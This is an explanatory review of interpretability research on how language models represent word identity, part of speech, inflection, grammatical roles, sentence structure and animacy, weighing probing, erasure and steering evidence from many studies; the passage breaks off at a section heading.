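The figures for repeated removal come from Elazar and colleagues. For grammatical relations, the method removed 738 directions from vectors with 768 coordinates, so the drop to 7% is weak evidence about grammatical relations in particular. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues reran the method, removing random directions hurt performance more than removing the targeted ones in two of the three cases. With mean projection, targeted removal hurt performance more than random removal in every case, but the estimated effect of removing the 12 part-of-speech labels fell from 32 percentage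 points to 7.

*LEACE* (2023) gives the mathematical basis for the gentler methods. It proves that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if the average vector is the same for every label. In the toy example, removing the plural direction makes the singular and plural averages both (0, 0). The LEACE method makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible.

In the paper's experiments on decoder models, erasing part-of-speech information before every layer of LLaMA 7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. This is strong evidence that the model relies on part-of-speech information, though the size of the effect is less certain. In Pythia 6.9B, the loss rose to 3.57, worse than the 2.66 for predicting tokens from their overall frequency, which suggests that the erasure disrupted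 more than part of speech.

A linear removal method can also leave non-linear traces of a property, and later layers may restore what the method removed. After Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered most of their usual accuracy.

### A probe's direction may not be the model's

Steering experiments with decoder models have found a similar gap between what probes can read and what the model uses. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, trained probes on six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight stages of the models' training. The probes could read the target variable almost perfectly from the start. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, adding the probe's direction to the vector moved the model's answer no more than adding random directions did. In four of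 the other five, it made the answer worse.

A null result like this does not prove that the models did not use the variable. Training can fit a probe to any difference that helps separate the labels, so the probe's direction can differ from the one that later layers use.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined this mismatch in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using a probe for whether a statement is true. They split the vectors into sparse-autoencoder features, then ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's true-or-false answer in 13% to 27% of cases. Removing the same number of features flipped the answer in 6% of cases when only the probe relied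 on them, and in 1% when they were chosen at random.

Removing a feature can affect a model more than removing a random direction does, even if the feature is not specific to one property. In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026), researchers removed features associated with ungrammatical sentences. This affected the models more than random removal did, but it often changed the likelihood of grammatical sentences about as much as that of ungrammatical ones. The features carried information about errors but were not cleanly separable from other information about the sentence.

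### What each test supports

The claim that a property is present in a vector is weak on its own. Hewitt and Liang note that if a vector preserves its input completely, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. For example, a probe can learn that "dogs" is plural from the word's identity alone, even if the model never groups it with other plurals.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
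|---|---|---|
| A non-linear probe succeeds with good selectivity, but a linear one fails | The property is present | Whether the model can extract it |
| A linear probe succeeds with good selectivity | The property is linearly readable at that layer | Whether later layers read it |
| Steering or patching changes the model's output as expected, and random changes of the same size do not | Later layers respond to that change | Whether they depend on it in ordinary text |
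| Removal harms the relevant predictions more than random removal does, and spares unrelated ones | The model uses the property from that layer onward | Whether it also uses copies at other tokens |
| Removal has no effect | The model does not need that linear information at that point for that task | Whether it used the property earlier, or still has it in another form |

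## Word identity, part of speech and inflection

A model can encode which vocabulary entry "dogs" is, its lexeme (the dictionary word that "dog" and "dogs" share), its part of speech, and its inflection, which here is plural. If a word has its own token, its embedding row can carry all of this before the first layer runs, but if the tokenizer splits the word, the early layers have to combine the pieces first.

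### Assembling a word from its pieces

Llama 2 7B's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into the tokens "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means "north" or "east" (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024, *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*). Each vector can draw only on tokens up to its own position, so "astern" is the first position where the model can represent the whole word.

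Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether a model's activation vectors distinguish 10,000 real words from nonsense words made by shuffling their pieces. They classified each vector by its nearest neighbours. In Llama 2 7B, accuracy at the last piece was close to chance in the first layers and 89% at layer 13. At the second-to-last piece it reached only 61%, so the vectors distinguish real words from nonsense mainly once the word is complete.

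Another test took the vector of a word's last piece from one layer and put it into a new prompt, in place of a word the model was supposed to repeat. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word in 64% of cases, although it had never received such vectors as input during training. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector worked. Either the model does not form a single vector for those words, or this method doesn't detect it.

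Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, looked for the parts of the model that assemble a word from its pieces. They split words that normally have their own token, such as "poor" into "po" and "or", and compared the last piece's vector with the vector for the intact word. Some splits gave a much closer match than others. Near the end of Llama 2 7B, the cosine similarity was 0.91 for "po" + "or" but only 0.48 for "err" + "or".

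They then copied the second layer's attention output at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run, and did the same for thousands of similar pairs. On average, this closed 53% of the gap between the two runs in similarity to the first word ("poor" here). Pairs that share their first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", have nearly identical attention outputs. For those pairs, copying the attention output closed 1% of the gap, while copying the MLP's output closed 53%. So attention brings in information about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines that information with the last piece.

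Kaplan and colleagues describe the MLP as looking the word up in an internal dictionary. When they removed the MLP outputs that resembled the whole word, which came from about 5% of the layers, the share of words they could read from the last piece fell from 85% to 18%. Removing random MLP outputs had little effect. Busigin and Pinter reject the lookup account. When they scaled the second layer's MLP output from zero to its normal size, the similarity to the intact word rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. This is weak evidence against a lookup, because gradually scaling up a vector would have a gradual effect even if the MLP had retrieved it all at once.

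The two groups also report different depths because they measured different things. Kaplan and colleagues measured when the last piece's vector looked most like the whole word's embedding row, which was around layer 15. Busigin and Pinter measured when the vector held enough information for the remaining layers to recover the word, which was layer 2 (counting from 0) for two-piece words and layer 6 for six-piece words. Across the twelve models they tested, this took one to five layers in models that used Llama's method of encoding position and five to ten in models that learned a separate vector for each position.

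Words that the tokenizer always splits have no intact version, so Busigin and Pinter could not test them. Probes by Li and Subramani give indirect evidence. A linear probe on the last piece of Russian words in Qwen2.5-7B identified the lexeme only 31.5% of the time at the embedding, but 96.0% a quarter of the way through the model. For German, accuracy rose from 48.0% to 94.2%. In a small model trained only on Russian, accuracy was already 89.6% at the embedding. The small model's higher starting accuracy is probably because Qwen's multilingual tokenizer splits Russian words into more pieces, although Li and Subramani report splitting rates only for English (about 36% of words for Llama 3.1 8B).

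As a model combines the tokens of a split word into a representation of the whole word, the individual tokens become harder to recover. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to recover the current token and the ones before it from a single vector. In the early layers, accuracy dropped sharply at the last token of a split word, even for that token itself, but not at other tokens. They found a similar pattern in Llama 3 8B and for names such as "Star Wars". This fits the earlier finding that many neurons in OPT models subtract the current token from the residual stream.

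The drop does not reliably show that a model treats a particular sequence as one word. Feucht and colleagues used it to pick out such sequences from Wikipedia text. About 45% of the sequences picked for Llama 2 7B were split words or names, compared with 5% for Llama 3 8B, and the method missed most of the split words in the text. Some of the other sequences picked for Llama 3 8B were plausible longer units, such as "gold medalists".

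### Part of speech

Many English words are nearly always the same part of speech, so a probe can often predict it from the word's embedding alone. "Dog", for example, is almost always a noun. The part of speech of a word like "run" depends on context, which attention can bring in from "the" in "the run" or "they" in "they run".

In a decoder model, the vector at a word depends only on that word and the ones before it, which sometimes aren't enough to determine the word's part of speech. Solinsky and Pakhomov give the example of "houses" after "The city". It is a verb if the sentence goes on to give the number of residents, and a noun if it goes on to describe the buildings. The vector at "houses" is the same in both cases, so no probe can classify both correctly.

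Li and Subramani's results for inflection also set a minimum accuracy for part of speech, which they did not probe for. They used eight labels: singular and plural for nouns; base, past and third person for verbs; and positive, comparative and superlative for adjectives ("tall", "taller", "tallest"). Each label belongs to only one part of speech, so a probe that picks the right label also gets the part of speech right. The table gives the percentage of correct labels for English words. Always guessing "noun" would get the part of speech right 49.5% of the time.

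| Model (width) | Embedding | 25% of depth | 50% | 75% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (4,096) | 91.2 | 97.1 | 97.4 | 97.6 | 96.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B (4,096) | 89.7 | 97.0 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.5 |
| Pythia 6.9B (4,096) | 94.2 | 98.2 | 97.4 | 96.6 | 95.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (3,584) | 91.5 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 97.3 | 95.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B (2,304) | 93.6 | 97.4 | 96.3 | 97.2 | 94.8 |
| BERT Large (1,024) | 93.8 | 97.2 | 97.8 | 96.6 | 94.9 |

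A quarter of the way through the layers (around layer 8 in Llama 3.1 8B), the probe's score for all five decoder models is at its highest or within half a point of it. The scores may reach this level sooner, since the table has no depths between the embedding and that point. At that depth, the probe makes about two-thirds fewer errors on Llama than it does at the embedding. Some of the improvement must come from context and some from combining the pieces of split words, but the table doesn't show how much comes from each.

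BERT can use the words on both sides, but its best result is about the same as those of the decoder models, which see only the words to the left. Not seeing the words to the right therefore seems to make little difference on average, though an average over all words is weak evidence about the ambiguous ones.

*Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) probed for nouns, verbs and adjectives at nine depths of Llama-3-8B. Further training generally raised probe accuracy in the later layers, even in comparison models trained without the extra information about concepts that the experiment was testing.

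*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) gave a well-known account in which BERT's layers follow the order of a traditional language-processing system, with part of speech first, then sentence structure, then meaning. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined the evidence and argued that depth alone cannot explain the pattern. The figures above agree with the earlier account in that part of speech becomes readable early. But it also stays readable to the last layer, in both BERT and the decoder models, so the sequence can at most describe when each property appears.

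### Inflection

Li and Subramani wanted to know whether models group "walked" with "jumped", which has the same inflection, or with "walk", which has the same lexeme. They trained probes for both properties on 25 models, using text in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. The table shows the results of their linear probes for English in Llama 3.1 8B. The "random" columns give accuracy on the control task.

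| Depth | Inflection, real | Inflection, random | Selectivity | Lexeme, real | Lexeme, random | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.912 | 0.871 | 0.041 | 0.864 | 0.867 | −0.003 |
| 25% | 0.971 | 0.455 | 0.516 | 0.794 | 0.662 | 0.132 |
| 50% | 0.974 | 0.492 | 0.482 | 0.796 | 0.650 | 0.146 |
| 75% | 0.976 | 0.502 | 0.474 | 0.816 | 0.676 | 0.140 |
| Last layer | 0.962 | 0.465 | 0.497 | 0.749 | 0.632 | 0.117 |

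The inflection result is the clearer of the two. In English, accuracy was about 0.9 or higher at every depth in every model, and selectivity beyond the embedding was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. Accuracy was also above 0.9 at most depths in Chinese, German, French and Russian, and between about 0.8 and 0.9 in Turkish.

Accuracy was lower than these averages for rare forms. Superlatives make up 0.5% of the English words, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B the linear probes classified 69% of them correctly, compared with 97% of plurals.

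At Llama's embedding, selectivity is only 0.04, because the probe can memorise a label for each word's row. A quarter of the way through the model, accuracy on the real labels is 6 points higher, while accuracy on the random labels has almost halved. The probe can still tell a plural noun from a past-tense verb even though memorising a label for each word has become much harder, which is good evidence that words with the same inflection have something in common in these vectors.

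Li and Subramani also compared the residual stream with the output of attention. In the middle layers, probes identified the lexeme 20% to 40% of the time from the attention output and 60% to 90% of the time from the stream. They identified inflection 70% to 100% of the time from either, with slightly higher accuracy from the stream. The stream has an advantage because it still includes the original embedding and everything earlier layers added. The attention figures also come from an average over all of a layer's attention heads (the units that attend to other tokens in parallel), which may have obscured what individual heads encode.

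In the steering experiment, adding a vector for another inflection changed the probe's prediction in 98% to 100% of cases at nearly every depth in most models. This result adds little to what the probe's accuracy already shows. The probe is linear, so its scores after steering are its original scores plus its scores for the added vector. If the probe correctly classifies the average vector for each inflection, a large enough steering vector is bound to change its prediction.

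According to the paper's abstract, steering works less well in the middle layers of models whose vectors there are concentrated in very few dimensions. In the detailed results, however, the one clear exception to the high rates is DeBERTa-v3-Large, which is not one of those models.

### Why the lexeme result is weaker

Li and Subramani conclude that models encode word identity prominently in the early layers and lose it later. Lexeme accuracy falls with depth. In English, it starts between 0.83 and 0.98, depending on the model, and ends between 0.31 and 0.79. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the identity of the token itself, which is easy to read in the earliest layers, then harder, then somewhat easier, and harder again near the output. Llama's lexeme accuracy in the table follows the same pattern.

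The probe's high early accuracy shows that the vector identifies the word form, but not that the model treats "walk" and "walked" as the same word. At Llama's embedding, the probe did no better on real lexemes (0.864) than on random labels (0.867), so it could have memorised the label for each form separately. The evidence for grouping is better in the middle layers, where accuracy is lower but selectivity reaches 0.15.

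Even a selectivity of 0.15 is hard to interpret, because the task limits how high selectivity can be. The English data contain 11,720 word forms for 7,848 lexemes, or about 1.5 forms per lexeme. If a lexeme has only one form, its real label is as arbitrary as a random one, and the probe has nothing to generalise from. Selectivity should therefore be higher in languages with more forms per lexeme, and the results from halfway through Qwen2.5-7B mostly follow that pattern.

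| Language | Forms per lexeme | Lexeme selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.0 | −0.001 |
| German | 1.3 | 0.104 |
| English | 1.5 | 0.121 |
| French | 1.8 | 0.145 |
| Russian | 2.9 | 0.218 |
| Turkish | 3.1 | 0.003 |

Turkish is the exception. Its data set is less than half the size of the next smallest, which may have made random labels easier to memorise. The non-linear probe was less accurate on the Turkish words and had a selectivity of 0.128. The Turkish results also need caution because the paper's text describes lexeme accuracy falling to 0.25, but its table of linear probes shows no final value below 0.61.

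Li and Subramani suggest that task difficulty explains part of the contrast between lexeme and inflection. A lexeme probe has thousands of possible labels, while an inflection probe has eight, and rare words account for many of the errors. This difficulty could make a modest loss of information look large, but it would not by itself make accuracy fall with depth, since the labels are the same at every layer.

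They also probed OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B at many points during training. The probes could read inflection almost from the start of training. As training went on, lexeme accuracy fell and selectivity rose, which suggests that the models came to distinguish individual word forms less sharply and group related forms more.

### Following "plural" from noun to verb

Solinsky and Pakhomov found that plural nouns at least partly share a direction at the embedding, which low selectivity there does not settle. They also traced the information about whether the noun is plural to the verb. They worked mainly with Pythia-70M, which has six layers and a width of 512. They gave the model unfinished sentences such as "The dogs that the woman sees", which should continue with "are" rather than "is", and compared these with versions about one dog.

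Their sparse autoencoders split the embedding, and the output of each attention part and MLP, into latents, as the entries in an autoencoder's dictionary are called. Plurality took this route:

1. **Embedding.** Several latents mark plural nouns, and each favours certain meanings. One is strongest for people ("women", "farmers"), another for objects ("balloons", "lamps"), and another for words to do with art and religion ("songs", "monks").
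2. **First MLP.** Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so the first MLP sees only the embedding, and what it adds depends on the token alone. It adds further plural latents, and some of these affect the choice of verb.
3. **Attention.** Later layers copy the information to the last token, either directly or by way of the token just after the noun, such as "that". When Solinsky and Pakhomov gave one of the noun's plural latents the value it has in the singular sentence, a latent for plural verbs at the last token moved 75% of the way to its own singular value.
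4. **Output.** The model favours singular verbs by default, and plurality mainly suppresses that preference. The latent that promotes plural verbs also promotes "sont" in French and "são" in Portuguese, both meaning "they are".

In three of the four sets of sentences, they found no latent for singular nouns that affected the verb. They concluded that Pythia marks plural nouns and treats singular as the default. The embeddings of Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results, except for one singular latent in Llama.

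The three models differ in how strongly a plural latent affects verb preference. The table covers the most influential plural latent in each model's embedding, for sentences like the one about the dogs. It shows how much of the difference in verb preference between the two versions disappears when that latent's value is replaced with its value from the other version.

| Model | Plural noun, singular value | Singular noun, plural value |
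|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 64% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 56% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 69% |

In Pythia and Gemma, removing the plural mark has a larger effect than adding it, as one might expect if singular is the default. In Llama, adding it has the larger effect. A single latent accounts for about half of the difference, which is also strong evidence that plural nouns share a direction in Llama's embedding, even though the probe's selectivity there was only 0.04.

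For these sentences, eight embedding latents affected the verb in Pythia, three in Gemma and two in Llama. Solinsky and Pakhomov interpret this as a sign that larger models represent grammatical number more simply. They also suspect that their autoencoders sometimes split one property into several near-duplicate latents, so the counts may partly reflect the method.

When the subject is plural, attention in Pythia also copies a plural latent onto every token of the clause that follows. In "The boys that the mother", the next verb should agree with "mother", but the copied latent pushes the model towards a plural verb. Removing the latent from "mother" strengthened the model's preference for a singular verb. A probe that detected "plural" at "mother" could therefore be detecting the number of "boys".

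## Subject, object and sentence structure

"Dog" is a noun in both "The dog chased the ball" and "The ball hit the dog", so a probe can usually identify its part of speech from the word alone. But it is the subject of the first sentence and the object of the second. Its embedding row is the same in both, so the model has to compute its role from the surrounding words.

Subject and object are grammatical roles, while agent (the one who acts) and patient (the one acted on) are semantic roles. The subject is usually the agent and the object is usually the patient, but in "The dog was chased by the fox" the dog is both the subject and the patient. Some of the studies below probed for grammatical roles and others for semantic ones.

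### What a left-to-right model can know at each word

In a decoder model, a token's vector depends only on the text up to that token, so grammatical roles become clear one word at a time.

| Token | What the words so far suggest | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| The **dog** | A first noun is probably the subject | What happens, and whether the dog does it |
| The dog **was** | "Dog" is the subject | Whether the dog acts ("was barking") or is acted on |
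| The dog was **chased** | The dog is the patient | Who chased it |
| The dog was chased by the **fox** | The fox is probably the agent | Whether the phrase goes on, as in "the fox hunters" |

A probe on the first noun of a sentence therefore tests only the model's guess about its role.

### Word meaning first, word order later

In *Deep Subjecthood*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues (2021) studied multilingual BERT, which was trained on many languages. For each of 24 languages, they collected 1,012 subjects and 1,012 objects from sentences that had both, such as "The lawyer chased the dog". They trained a small non-linear probe to tell subjects from objects at the embedding layer and at each of the model's 12 layers. Accuracy peaked at layers 7 to 10, where it was above 90% for most languages, compared with 50% for guessing.

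Memorised words can't explain much of the probes' success, because the probes also worked on languages they had not been trained on, where those words would be of little use. At layer 10, their average accuracy across all pairs of languages was 82.6%.

The probes' labels also reflected a grammatical rule that did not appear in their training sentences, which all had both a subject and an object. Basque treats the subject of a verb with no object, as in "The man slept", like the object of other verbs, and Hindi and Urdu do so some of the time. Probes trained on these three languages were more likely than probes trained on the others to label such nouns as objects. They still tended towards the more common system, which treats these nouns like the subjects of other verbs, and three languages are a small sample.

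The probes did not clearly classify passive subjects, such as "lawyer" in "The lawyer was chased by a cat", as either subjects or objects. They were also more likely to label a noun as a subject if it was animate. So the distinction they had learned was partly between agents and patients, and not purely grammatical.

A probe with high average accuracy may still rely heavily on the nouns themselves. Given only the words "chef", "onion" and "chopped", most people would guess that the chef did the chopping. In *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) therefore separated nouns in their expected role from nouns in an unexpected one, as in "The onion chopped the chef". They trained probes on 864 English subjects and 864 objects, using BERT and OpenAI's 2019 decoder model, GPT-2.

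A noun's expected role was the one the probe predicted from the noun's embedding alone. This first probe is therefore right about every noun in its expected role and wrong about all the others, so only the results from later layers are informative. Accuracy stayed high at every layer for nouns in expected roles, but for nouns in unexpected roles, the early layers still mostly reflected the noun's meaning, and the probes became accurate only after the middle of the model. Because most nouns in ordinary text are in their expected role, average accuracy over all nouns would have looked high at every layer.

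Two further tests checked that word order was responsible:

- **Swapping.** The researchers exchanged the subject and object of real sentences, which produced oddities such as "A hand raises her girl". In the higher layers, the probes classified the nouns correctly in both versions with high accuracy. Both versions contain the same words, so only their order could have made the difference.
- **Scrambling.** They shuffled sentences so that no word moved more than two places, then trained and tested new probes on them. For nouns in unexpected roles, accuracy was close to chance. Knowing roughly whether a noun comes early or late in the sentence is therefore not enough.

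GPT-2 gave similar results, so the shift from word meaning to word order isn't limited to BERT. But the two models can't process the first noun in the same way, because at "onion" in "The onion chopped the chef", BERT can use the verb, while GPT-2 has processed only "The onion". A probe on GPT-2 could do well just by detecting whether a verb has come before the noun.

### Who did what to whom in decoder models

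In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for semantic roles in vectors that can draw on the whole sentence. They tested BERT and the decoder models GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B. The last two have a width of 4,096. In the decoders they recorded the vector at the full stop.

The first experiment compared 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", with their passive versions ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and with versions that reversed the roles ("The author saved the lawyer"). In all four models, and across layers, the original was closer to the reversed sentence than to the passive one. People who rated the same kinds of pairs judged the passive sentence to be closer.

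This shows that sentence form affects the overall vector more than roles do. A few directions could still encode roles perfectly while having little effect on the similarity of whole vectors. In the second experiment, the researchers looked for such directions using 1,200 sentences about giving, in 12 constructions, including "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". They trained a linear classifier on ten of the constructions to predict, from the difference between two sentence vectors, whether the same person did the giving in both sentences. They then tested it on the other two constructions.

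Accuracy was mostly below 60%, and chance is 50%. The best layer, which was in GPT-2, averaged about 63%, but its score ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which two constructions were held out. Such a range would be expected if the classifier had found cues that point to the right answer for some constructions and the wrong answer for others.

These low scores are only moderate evidence that the vectors lack linear information about roles. The classifier had to compare two sentences, which is a less direct test than finding the agent in one. It also used the vector from only one position, and there is no obvious reason for a model to store every role at the full stop. BERT's attention weights were more informative. A classifier that used the weights of one attention head in layer 11 was right 79% of the time, and in most constructions the verb attended more to the agent than to the patient.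 This shows that BERT computes something about roles, even if little of it reaches the vector that summarises the sentence. The researchers could not run this test on the decoders because it needs attention in both directions.

In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) found more role information in decoders, though the decoders they tested were much smaller. They trained four models on Wikipedia text, then gave them a question such as "Who took a walk?" followed by a sentence. A linear readout had to mark where the answer started and ended. The table gives F1 scores, which measure the overlap between the predicted and correct answers, as percentages.

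| Parameters, without embeddings | Random layers, kept fixed | Pretrained layers, kept fixed | Everything trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 |

Fixed pretrained layers scored 12 to 19 points higher than fixed random ones. The researchers trained the readout and the token embeddings in both cases, so the gap must come from what the layers learned by predicting text.

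The middle column still overstates what the original vectors contain, because the embeddings had adapted to the task. Probes trained on the unmodified vectors, with only 500 examples, scored between 10 and 26. In a stricter test, the researchers trained only the readout and the embedding of the marker between question and sentence. In this test, the pretrained layers had a statistically significant advantage only in the two largest models. Word prediction alone seems to teach small decoders some role information, but much less than training on the task.

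Griffiths and Musolesi also looked for MLP neurons that respond to agents, and disabled them before training on the questions. The score on questions about agents fell by 2.9 and 1.9 points in the two smallest models, but rose by 1.9 and 14.4 points in the two largest. Each figure comes from a single training run. In repeated runs with GPT-2 and Pythia models, disabling such neurons also lowered the score less as model size increased, so a larger model may not depend on a neuron that looks like an "agent neuron".

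### Reading a whole tree from distances

Subject and object are only two of the grammatical links between words in a sentence. Linguists often draw all of these links as a dependency tree, which links every word but one to the word it depends on. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", "store" comes right before "was", but the subject of "was" is "chef". In the tree, "chef" is one link from "was" and "store" is four links away.

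In 2019, Hewitt and Manning proposed the structural probe, which tests whether a model's vectors encode these distances. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's own introduction to the method, gives the squared distance between words *i* and *j* as:

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Here *h* is a word's activation vector and B is a matrix whose rows are directions. The formula squares the difference between the two words' projections on each direction and adds up the squares. Training fits a single B so that these sums match the number of links between the words in the tree as closely as possible, for every pair of words in each training sentence. A second probe, trained the same way, estimates a word's depth in the tree as ‖Bh‖².

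This example uses invented values to show how distances can encode a tree. Each link on the path from "was" to "store" has its own direction, and a word's projection on that direction is 1 if the link lies between the word and "was".

| Word | Link 1 | Link 2 | Link 3 | Link 4 | Squared distance from "was" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| was | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| chef | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| went | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
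| to | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| store | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The squared distances equal the number of links for every pair, including "store" and "chef", which are three apart. Ordinary distances would not add up in this way, because "store" would be only twice as far from "was" as "chef" is. Hewitt also reports that squared distances worked considerably better in practice.

The method recovers a tree by joining all the words with the shortest possible set of connections. Using vectors from layer 7 of BERT-base, it found 79.8% of the links in a standard collection of parsed sentences, and using layer 15 of BERT-large, it found 82.5%, according to the website Oliver's Notes. These scores don't measure whether the method identifies which word in a pair depends on the other. The probe could not recover trees from ELMo's first vectors, which encode each word without its context, so the matrix B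 was not parsing the sentences by itself.

The result is good evidence that BERT's vectors reflect sentence structure. But it does not apply directly to decoders such as Llama, where only the vector at "was" could record the link between "was" and "chef".

### Structure and meaning across layers

In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) compared how DeepSeek-V3, a decoder model with 671 billion parameters, encodes sentence structure and meaning. They collected about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They also collected paraphrases with the same meaning but a different structure.

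Their similarity score is 1 if sentences that are closest to each other in one set always have partners that are closest to each other in the other set, and 0 if the two sets are unrelated. When the researchers joined the vectors of the last six tokens, sentences with matching structure scored above 0.7 at every layer. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and their score dropped clearly only at the last layer.

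Structure scores high from the first layers on, probably because "structure" here means a sequence of parts of speech. Much of that information is already in the embeddings, before the model has related any word to another. The high score therefore need not contradict the finding that unexpected grammatical roles become readable only after the middle layers.

Acevedo and colleagues also tested whether structure and meaning can be separated. For each sentence, they averaged the vectors of other sentences with the same part-of-speech sequence to get a structure vector, and the vectors of its translations into six languages to get a meaning vector. They then removed the component of the sentence's vector along one or the other. The table gives the best result at any layer for naming the part-of-speech sequence and for ranking a sentence's paraphrase among the three closest candidates.

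| Component removed | Part-of-speech sequence | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% |
| Structure | 10% | 90% |
| Meaning | 85% | 66% |
| Structure vector chosen at random | 81% | 85% |
| Meaning vector chosen at random | 85% | 83% |

The separation was almost clean in this test but less so on the neighbour score, where removing structure also made paraphrases less similar, especially in the central layers. The sentences had at most ten words, and the researchers did not check how removing structure affects the text the model writes.

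He, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, also found that meaning tends to become readable in later layers than grammatical form. They probed the last token of sentences in base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. For form, the probe had to distinguish "The cats annoy Tim" from "The cats annoys Tim". For meaning, it had to distinguish "A whisk adds air to a mixture" from "A cup adds air to a mixture". In all six models, the probe generally first reached 95% of its best score at a later layer for meaning than for form.

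The meaning task really tests knowledge about objects, and the probes were worse at it overall. The delay could therefore reflect the extra layers a model needs to bring in facts about objects such as whisks, so it is weak evidence of when a model works out who did what. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (Bai Li, 2022) found the same order by another method. In BERT and two similar models, grammatical errors made a word's vector look unusual at an earlier layer than errors of meaning did.

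### Where the middle is

*What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues, 2024, since updated with newer models) gives the broadest comparison of layers. It covers 43 models from 10 families, with 100 million to 14 billion parameters. Most are decoder transformers, and the rest are state-space and recurrent models, which carry a running summary of the text forward instead of attending to earlier tokens.

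The researchers generated 7,700 sentences with relative clauses and described each by 12 properties. One was whether the noun before the clause is its subject ("the dog that chased the cat") or its object ("the dog that the cat chased"). Another was whether the clause interrupts the main sentence. They recorded the vector at the full stop and tried to predict how far apart any two sentences would be:

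predicted distance = √(dᵀWd)

In this formula, *d* lists how much the two sentences differ on each property, and W is a matrix of learned weights for the properties and their combinations. This test is stricter than probing because a property counts only if it affects the distances between whole vectors, whereas a probe can succeed if the property is readable from one small part of the vector.

The rank correlation between predicted and actual distances was about 0.2 in the early and late layers and between 0.5 and 0.7 in the middle. In many models, the two relative-clause properties also mattered most in the middle layers. The smallest Pythia models, with 70 and 160 million parameters, showed so little of this structure that the researchers left them out.

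Models of different sizes from one family tended to peak at a similar fraction of their depth, but that fraction differed between families. Layer 14 of Pythia-6.9B, for example, closely resembled layer 21 of Mamba-790M, a much smaller state-space model, because the type of relative clause dominated both. Clause type had little effect at layer 16 of Qwen3-4B, although Qwen3-4B is closer to Pythia-6.9B in size and design than Mamba-790M is. Across all 43 models, release date and family predicted similarity between profiles better than size did, and architecture type predicted little.

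Other studies also found sentence structure around the middle layers, but at different depths. The best layers for the structural probe were about 60% of the way through BERT, and those for subjects and objects in multilingual BERT were between 58% and 83%. Paraphrases became similar earlier in Gemma 3 12B than in DeepSeek-V3, and their similarity in Gemma then dipped. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) cites earlier work in which grammatical features were spread throughout GPT-2's layers and varied with sentence complexity. The layer that encodes a relation most clearly in BERT or Pythia is therefore a poor guide to which of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers does so.

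## Animacy

Animate nouns, such as "dog" and "engineer", refer to things that are alive and sentient or that can act on purpose, while nouns such as "ball" and "storm" are inanimate. The probes for grammatical role in multilingual BERT relied partly on animacy, since they were more likely to label animate nouns as subjects.

English usually marks plural nouns with an "s", but it has no ending for animacy. Apart from a few pronouns such as "who" and "which", it shows the distinction mainly through which words can go together. For example, a person can walk or think, but a fork can't. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2023), in *When Language Models Fall in Love*, point out that a model trained only on text has to learn animacy from such patterns, while people also learn it from what they see and touch.

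Animacy also comes in degrees. *The Cross-linguistic Role of Animacy in Grammar Structures* (Gregorio, Gay et al., 2025) describes a hierarchy with personal pronouns at the top, followed by humans, other animate beings and inanimate things. The grammar of several languages reflects this ranking. People's intuitions don't match it exactly. In the ratings used in *Embedding derived animacy rankings offer insights into the sources of grammatical animacy* (Li, 2025), many animals were rated at least as animate as humans. Li also ranked nouns by projecting their word embeddings onto an animacy direction, which suits a graded property because a projection gives a number rather than just a yes or no.

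Context can override a noun's usual animacy, as in a story about a peanut in love. The model then has to infer animacy from the surrounding words, as it does with grammatical role.

### A peanut in love

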